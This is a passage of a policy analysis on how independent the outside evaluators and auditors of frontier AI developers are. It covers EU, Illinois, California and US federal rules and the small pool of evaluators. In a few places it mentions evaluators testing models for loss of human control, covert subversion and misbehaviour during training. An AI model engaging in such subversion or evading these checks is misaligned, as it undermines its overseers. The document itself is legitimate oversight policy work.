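If Harrow finishes its report 20 days before the launch, it can publish the failure rate six days before it. The arbiter might not decide about the twentieth message until four days after the launch. That delay is tolerable because the detail matters mainly to specialists, but it would not be tolerable if the developer could hold back the whole report.

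The clause needs two exceptions. The first is to allow time for repairs, which is one of the principles OpenAI wants assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). If the model is already public, even a brief description of a flaw may attract attackers, so the developer could have one extension of, say, 30 days. An unreleased model needs no extension, because the developer can postpone the launch.

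The second exception is for internal-only models, since a report could reveal a product the developer has not announced. The evaluator could give its findings to the board at once and publish them when the model is released or after six months, whichever is sooner. A permanent ban on publication would hide dangers in models that a developer uses for its own research and never sells.

A neutral arbiter may be hard to find, because the job requires technical knowledge, secure handling of secrets and no ties to either side. OpenAI's safety committee is quick to reach and can see confidential material, but it is not neutral, since it is part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. A standing panel of former judges with technical advisers would be better, with one member drawn by lot to decide each dispute. Developers should pay for the panel through a common fund, because a small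 evaluator that had to share the cost might give in to avoid it.

### Retaliation after publication

Even if Harrow wins the dispute, the developer can punish it later. A contract can rule out the crudest methods. The developer could promise not to sue over an honest finding, and to sue over a disclosure only if the evaluator published something the arbiter had ordered it to remove. It could also agree to give the arbiter written reasons before cutting off an evaluator's access.

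It is much harder to stop a developer from quietly choosing another evaluator for the next model. The developer could say that it needed different expertise, and that might be true. The secure funding the letter demands would help an evaluator survive losing a client, but it would not give the evaluator access to the next model. To get that access, Harrow needs a fixed term that covers several models, or a system in which the developer doesn't choose its evaluator.

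## Independence rules for evaluators in European Union law

So far, evaluators have had to negotiate most of their independence with each developer. European law sets some of the terms, but its most specific rules protect other kinds of testers. A voluntary code covers evaluators of frontier models. It defines independence broadly and allows two exemptions from outside testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to test a model itself or appoint its own experts to do so.

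### Certifiers of high-risk AI systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classes some AI systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recognising faces or screening job applicants. Most developers of these systems may check their own compliance. They need a notified body, the same kind of private certifier that approves medical devices, in two main cases:

- The system identifies or categorises people by their physical features, and the developer has not fully applied official technical standards, or none exist.
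- The AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside certification under another EU law.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that could conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. The developer still chooses the notified body and pays it.

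These certifiers will have little work for some time. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. One reason for the delay was that countries had not designated enough notified bodies, as also happened with medical devices.

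Even then, no notified body will have to test a frontier model itself. A hiring tool built on a frontier model would be high-risk, but the tool's developer could assess it without a notified body.

### A voluntary code for frontier models

Frontier models fall under separate rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't mention outside evaluators. The duty to use them comes from the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply.

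Developers can choose whether to sign. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, saw a strong incentive to do so, because regulators would presume that signatories comply with the Act. But according to the chapter itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but could try to do so with internal tests alone.

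The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Who counts as independent

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

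The definition addresses the right problem but sets no thresholds. Larkfield, the invented evaluator that earns 40% of its income from one developer, would probably fail. It is less clear whether an evaluator would pass if it earned 10% of its income from a developer or received free computing credits. The definition doesn't mention contingent fees or advisory work, though a regulator could argue that either gives the developer control. It doesn't mention competitors either, so on a literal reading, a rival developer with no financial ties could count as independent. Article 31, by contrast, rules out a certifier that depends on a competitor.

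The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is working on more precise criteria. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the response was positive but participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The proposal reflects the office's current views and is not binding.

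### What developers must arrange before release

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires a developer to have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. This testing is part of the full risk assessment that the developer must complete before release. The assessment always covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

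An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, adequate security and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees. In return, the developer must provide:

- adequate access, including, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions and earlier test results
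- enough computing power and engineering support
- enough time, for which the chapter gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's prompts and results without permission. This makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular evaluator's test.

The developer still chooses the evaluator. It must explain to the AI Office how the evaluator is qualified, but it does not have to say whether it passed over an equally qualified evaluator who was stricter. Appendix 3.5 therefore does little to prevent opinion shopping.

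### The exemption for similarly safe models

A developer can skip outside testing for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To claim this exemption, it has to show that:

1. The reference model was on the market before the chapter appeared, or has completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has the report.
2. The developer knows the reference model well enough to compare the two, and has no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.
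3. The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
4. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight tests, apart from negligible errors and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
5. No known difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

The developer must leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty and justify the claim in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

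The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already tested. It should rarely cover a developer's new flagship, which will usually outscore earlier models. But the reference model need not have had an outside test. It could predate the Code or have been exempt itself.

Small increases could also add up. Suppose each new model scores one point higher than its reference model on a hacking test, and the developer treats every increase as minor. If each model becomes the reference for the next, the tenth will score ten points above the original, and no outsider will have tested it. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that an independent evaluator tested.

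### The exemption for failing to find an evaluator

A developer is also exempt if it looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must then treat the lack of an outside test as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must explain how it met these conditions.

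Some exemption of this kind is necessary, because a developer cannot force an evaluator to accept the work. But the chapter sets no minimum fee for the offer and does not forbid a clause that lets the developer block publication. A developer could therefore make an unattractive offer and truthfully report that nobody qualified had accepted it. The AI Office should ask to see the offers that evaluators rejected and the evaluators' reasons for rejecting them.

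### Publication rights after release

Evaluators have stronger rights once a model is on the market. Unless the model is similarly safe to a reference model, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must also publish its criteria for selecting evaluators.

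The developer may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

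This is much better for evaluators than a contract that requires the developer's approval. It probably also stops a developer from cutting off an evaluator's access as punishment, since that would be retaliation by technical means. But the protection covers testing after release. For tests before release, the chapter sets no publication deadline and leaves existing confidentiality agreements in force, so a contract could still keep a finding from the public while people decide whether to use the model.

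### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must send the office a report with no redactions except those required by national security law. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. The full report covers the test results, the access that outside evaluators had and how their findings affected the decision to release the model.

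The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 2% of a test's transcripts show the model giving dangerous help, five random transcripts have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of including at least one of them, while 100 have about an 87% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should for the most serious risks.

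The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. The summary only has to describe the results and safeguards in broad terms, so readers may not learn whether a developer used an exemption or which evaluators it chose.

The AI Office has started to ask about compliance. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), by a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes formal requests that the office sent on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests do not show how often outsiders test models before release, but the developers' answers could.

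Access to documents may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the EU AI Office still relies partly on developers' own definitions of safety, and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. A public list of these choices would make them easier to compare without forcing every developer to make the same ones.

### The Commission's own tests

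Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model without the developer's agreement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, which reproduces the text, the office must first consult the board of national representatives. It can then evaluate the model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel.

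*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission can demand the same access that the developer's employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers did. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, or breaks other rules on general-purpose models, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

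The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider:

- any owners, managers, staff or resources they share with a developer
- their contracts with the tested developer, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months
- any earlier evaluations they carried out for the Commission.

The Commission weighs these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. This flexibility is useful because many experienced evaluators have worked for at least one developer, but it leaves a lot to the Commission's judgement. Experts must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

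The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public tender or directly from its scientific panel. The developer may object with reasons but has no veto. If the objection clearly proves that an expert does not meet the legal criteria, the Commission may end the appointment. This is the closest EU law comes to assigning evaluators, as Gujarat did with pollution auditors. The Commission could also use the experts for back-checks, by having them test a model that the developer's chosen evaluator had already cleared. However, the experts owe the Commission confidentiality and have no right of their own to publish.

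The known enforcement steps so far are mostly requests for information. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The spokesman was describing the Commission's powers, not announcing a decision to test a particular model.

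Staffing limits how often the Commission can use these powers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The scientific panel adds up to 60 outside experts, whose two-year terms began on 1 June 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). An occasional test can still deter developers if they cannot predict which model the Commission will choose, but it cannot replace regular outside testing.

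### How the rules for platform auditors compare

EU law is more specific about the auditors of very large online platforms and search engines. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires these companies to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor:

- may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it
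- may not audit the same company under this law for more than ten years in a row
- may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and may not unduly influence the work. It must later publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information. The rules are limited because the company chooses the auditor and may still buy unrelated services from it, and the ten-year cap on using the same auditor cannot force a change before the 2030s.

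Most of the first audit reports came out in late 2024. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited Meta's and Google's services, and KPMG, another of the four, audited TikTok. The consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, audited Wikipedia.

Auditors found that the law left important terms undefined, so they often relied on definitions and benchmarks that the companies supplied. Some also declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating. Critics objected that a company could largely set its own standard, and that the audits focused more on procedures than on whether the platforms had reduced harm. The criticism is fair, but better independence rules would not have solved the problem, because an auditor or AI evaluator with no conflicts of interest still needs a standard to measure the company against.

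### Industry objections to outside access

While the experts were drafting the Code, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to the access proposed for outside evaluators. The draft called for "non-restrictive" access, along with time, engineering support and computing power. The paper argued that this went far beyond current practice, in which developers give selected testers access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It argued instead for methods that need less access and take place after release, such as outside research and rewards for reporting flaws.

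The security concern is reasonable, especially for a version without safeguards, which would be dangerous if leaked. The final chapter partly addresses it by calling for "adequate" access, requiring evaluators to have security procedures, and letting developers provide post-release access on their own premises or hardware. But it keeps the outside test before release. This is right because a reward for finding flaws in a public model comes too late to protect the first people those flaws harm.

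Current practice is also a poor benchmark. CSET cites an assessment in which fewer than half of the developers reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. Its analysts support the chapter because it goes beyond what developers already do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that, for the Commission's own tests, regulators need deep access to detect the risks the Act is meant to address. That argument applies equally to evaluators that developers hire.

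### What the law requires and what it leaves out

The table compares the rules for the two kinds of frontier evaluator with those for platform auditors.

| Issue | Evaluators under the Code | Experts the Commission appoints | Platform auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Developer | Commission | Platform |
| Contingent fees | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | Banned |
| Other paid work | No explicit limit | Commission considers recent contracts | Related services banned for 12 months before and after |
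| Maximum term | None | None, but earlier appointments count | Ten years in a row |
| Publication | Delay normally limited to 30 business days, but only after release | No right to publish | Platform must publish the report |

For evaluators of frontier AI, EU law has a general test of independence, some protection from retaliation, and a power to appoint experts whom the developer did not choose. The test comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, so it does not bind every developer. EU law does not require accreditation, rotation or joint audits, and it has no routine back-checks of evaluators' work. The AI Act creates no specific liability for careless evaluators.

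The simplest improvement would be to copy the platform auditors' rules on fees and other paid work into the Code, since those rules don't depend on agreement about how to test a model. The AI Office is already considering some harder questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop asks what evaluators who work inside a developer should be allowed to publish, who could grade them, and whether they need cooling-off periods and individual rotation.

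## Independence rules for AI auditors in United States law

Illinois is the first American state to require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer keeps its own safety promises, but the developer will choose the auditor. Two California laws set rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Federal action is limited to a White House accord with AI companies and several bills that have not passed.

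### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

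Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It requires audits only of "large frontier developers", those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first reaches that size, whichever is later.

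The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part
- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally
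- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

None of this requires the auditor to test a model. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to running a biology test on every new model and forbids release if the score exceeds 70. If the developer skipped the test for one model, the auditor should report it. But a developer that follows the framework has complied even if 70 is far too high, and the Act does not require the auditor to judge the limit. The EU's platform audits had a similar weakness.

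The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Frontier AI has no settled auditing standards, so each developer and its auditor will have to work out what the phrase requires.

The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but leave fewer records for anyone who later checks the auditor's work.

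### Gaps in the Illinois independence rules

The Act prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The developer can otherwise pay whatever fee the two agree on and hire a different auditor the following year.

The first ban does not cover a competitor's interest in the auditor. If Scale AI offered these audits, Meta could not hire it, because Meta is a part-owner. One of Meta's rivals could, even though Meta might gain from a harsh report.

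The Act does not define "financial interest" or mention advisory work. A court might decide that a large consulting contract counts, but the phrase more naturally refers to shares or loans. So Larkfield, the invented evaluator, could probably audit a developer whose safeguards it had helped design, but its report would have to describe how it manages conflicts of interest and disclose those of the staff involved.

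The developer also controls publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns permit. The auditor has no right to publish its own version. The Act does not expressly forbid redactions that hide an unfavourable finding, whereas AEF-1 does.

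State officials receive the redacted copy too. The Act protects any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, but does not entitle them to demand one. They may therefore know less than the EU's AI Office, which receives developers' own reports almost in full. Outsiders will at least be able to see when a developer changes auditor, because the report must list the people who did the work and carry the lead auditor's signature.

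Failing to follow the framework is a violation, and an unfavorable audit report would be evidence of it, which gives the developer a reason to want a lenient auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU can fine developers 3% or more. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and does not provide for anyone to inspect auditors' work.

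### Who the California laws cover

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. This probably includes an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework required by the state's 2025 frontier AI law, but would not normally include a test of whether a model can write malware.

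Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a frontier developer to have an audit. SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The 2025 law doesn't require an audit either, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

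SB 813 creates a status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or ending it. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept a contingent fee. The agency must also consider whether the IVO depends on the assessed company for its operations or management, and whether it reaches its conclusions freely. This test closely resembles the one in the EU Code of Practice. Like the Code, SB 813 does not limit the share of its income an IVO may earn from one client.

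The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge will be useful, but their employers will help write the criteria for the organisations that may assess them. Publishing the groups' advice would let outsiders see whether the companies had weakened the criteria.

Under an earlier draft, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators were right to drop this presumption, because it would have made a lenient certifier more valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

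### Conflict rules for registered auditors

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these rules:

- Conflicts of interest: an auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count by itself.
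- Self-review: an auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially helped to design, build or operate for the client.
- Former employees: someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit may not join the team within 12 months of working for the client.
- Job offers: nobody on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept employment with the client while taking part.
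- Whistleblowers: an auditor may not stop its employees from reporting suspected violations to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. These protections cover the auditor's staff, not the developer's.

Larkfield would fail the self-review rule. The rule on conflicts of interest is also broader than the Illinois ban, and could apply to an auditor partly owned by a competitor of the client. But the rule on job offers is weaker than in an earlier draft, which barred an auditor from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, the lead auditor could apply for a job with the client the day after finishing the audit.

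The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must state in the report what it could not assess and where its access was insufficient, and must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general.

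Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but two firms selling the same audit may answer to different authorities.

### The enacted laws compared

| Issue | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
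|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, the largest every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Selection | Developer chooses | Client chooses | Client chooses |
| Payment | Contingent fees and financial interests banned | Contingent fees banned | Interests that would impair independence banned; no express ban on contingent fees |
| Advisory work | No express limit | General criteria on conflicts | No auditing of one's own work |
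| Rotation | None | None | None |
| Oversight of auditors | None | State grants and can withdraw IVO status | Registration, complaints and removal |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | No duty to publish assessments | Report goes to the client |
| Liability | Fines for the developer; no new right for victims to sue | No liability merely for ignoring a standard | Removal and referral; no specific right to damages |

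Illinois requires audits, while California has better rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. Illinois could require its auditors to follow the rules on self-review and former employees in California's AB 1405, and California could adopt Illinois's rule on publication. Neither state has anything like the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, so developers can still look for an auditor who will give them a favorable opinion.

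### Whether a registry is premature

A registry lets customers see who offers audits and what methods they claim to use, and gives people somewhere to report misconduct. Its supporters also argued that it could build confidence in AI audits before the state required any. At a California Senate hearing in July 2025, the chief executive of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supported AB 1405, compared AI auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements.

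The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of the hearing. The Chamber argued that there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses, some of which might have to pay for audits if the state later required them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists other industry associations, including TechCA, as opponents.

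The Chamber objected to an earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) dates to April 2025. The final law is stricter about self-review and requires each audit team to have the necessary expertise. It also delays the registry from 2027 to 2029, a year after the deadline for SB 813's criteria. Those criteria apply only to IVOs, but the agency can adopt further professional standards for registered auditors who are not licensed accountants.

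The delay doesn't fully answer the objection, because setting a deadline for criteria doesn't guarantee that the criteria will be good. But rules against auditing one's own work or negotiating for a job during an audit make sense under almost any testing standard. A state that waited for agreement on tests would leave those conflicts unregulated in the meantime.

The Chamber's argument about false confidence is stronger. The state must announce that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, and customers may well take the number as a mark of quality. The registry could reduce this risk by showing beside each number the kinds of audit the firm has done and any accreditation it holds.

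### What would make an audit useful

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supports outside assessment but requires more than independence. CDT warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

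The Illinois audit partly fails the second of these tests. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harmed 1,000 people one at a time would fall outside the definition. A narrow audit can still be worthwhile, since frontier rules mainly aim to prevent catastrophes, but a clean report should not suggest that a model is safe in other ways.

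A narrow scope can also make an audit ineffective. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A frontier developer could likewise satisfy an auditor by keeping modest promises in its framework. The audit would be more effective if the state set minimum contents for the framework, such as which dangers the developer must test for and when it must hold back a model.

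CDT's chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, told CIO Dive that audits work best against a defined standard, and called California's laws a first step towards a system with more required audits. But CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. Legislation cannot solve that problem, though it can require auditors to state the limits of their evidence, as AB 1405 does.

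### Plans in California and Virginia

California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). They include compulsory independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

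Testing a model during training would require much deeper access than testing a finished one. Evaluators could get that access by being embedded in the company, though a developer might instead give outsiders access to selected versions as training proceeds. If California requires developers to embed evaluators, the law should also specify who controls the evaluators' reports, a main issue in the open letter on embedded evaluators.

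A 2026 Virginia law, HB 797, directs a legislative commission to study and recommend a system for licensing IVOs under a new or existing agency. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. With licensing, Virginia could require auditors to prove their competence before they start work, whereas California mostly uses its registry to collect information and act on complaints.

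### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. It also calls for a committee of independent board members to oversee the findings and the company's response.

According to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), the accord does not specify who may carry out these assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore claim to have met the same commitment after very different checks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of assessors' work.

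Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could win business if the accord required accreditation, but the criticism is still valid. As Desai describes the accord, a developer could hire Larkfield to assess its own safeguards and call the assessment independent.

The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act only if the federal rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The accord's assessments are voluntary, and it does not define independence.

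### Verification in the federal bills

OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, though it called California's laws a step in the right direction. One model is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of 2 June from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Under the draft, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would audit whether developers complied with the law and assess whether their frameworks, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate.

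The second task goes beyond the Illinois audit because the IVO would judge the developer's safety limits as well as whether the developer kept to them. But the draft defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, which the benefits of a popular model might easily exceed. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion. No IVO can estimate such a small probability with confidence, so one that wanted to please a developer could choose a low figure and defend it.

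The draft also included a section on "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, which could have displaced the Illinois audit. MLex (2026) reported that Trahan and a colleague introduced a bipartisan bill in July. It also quoted Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

By early December Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators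 inside AI companies.

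## Whether the rules can work with so few frontier evaluators

The Illinois audits and the verification bills in Congress depend on developers finding qualified outsiders to hire. By late 2026, developers, evaluators and the press had named about ten organisations that test frontier models or review developers' safety work through official arrangements. Some independence rules, such as a right to publish, need only one evaluator, but rotation, random assignment and joint tests need several in the same field, and some fields have only one private evaluator.

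### Counting the evaluators

California's registry of auditors will not open until 2029, so this count relies on public announcements and press reports. It includes any organisation that a source names as testing a leading developer's models or safeguards, or reviewing the developer's safety evidence, by agreement with that developer.

| Field | Private evaluators | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|
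| Biology | SecureBio | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Hacking | Irregular | Both |
| Autonomy and misalignment | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, Redwood, Faculty | Both, for software development |
| Company safeguards | METR, Apollo Research, Faculty | Both |

That makes eight private organisations and two government ones. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

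The count is a minimum, because some system cards mention evaluators without naming them. It leaves out Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was only in early talks with Anthropic in October. It also leaves out firms that test AI systems mainly for other customers, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, but they include groups such as CDT that work mainly on policy.

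METR has only six staff working inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Few evaluators could meet that standard alone.

A developer that hires several evaluators doesn't necessarily get a second opinion on any one question. OpenAI has four, but the tasks Mowshowitz describes for them are largely separate. Apollo looks for covert subversion. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. So on many questions, OpenAI will hear from only one evaluator.

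### Who funds them and where their staff come from

METR is the only organisation that both Anthropic and OpenAI have named for their new programmes, and it has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies on donors instead of fees, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Accenture has a different arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

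Goodfire's position shows how quickly an evaluator could become part of a developer. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

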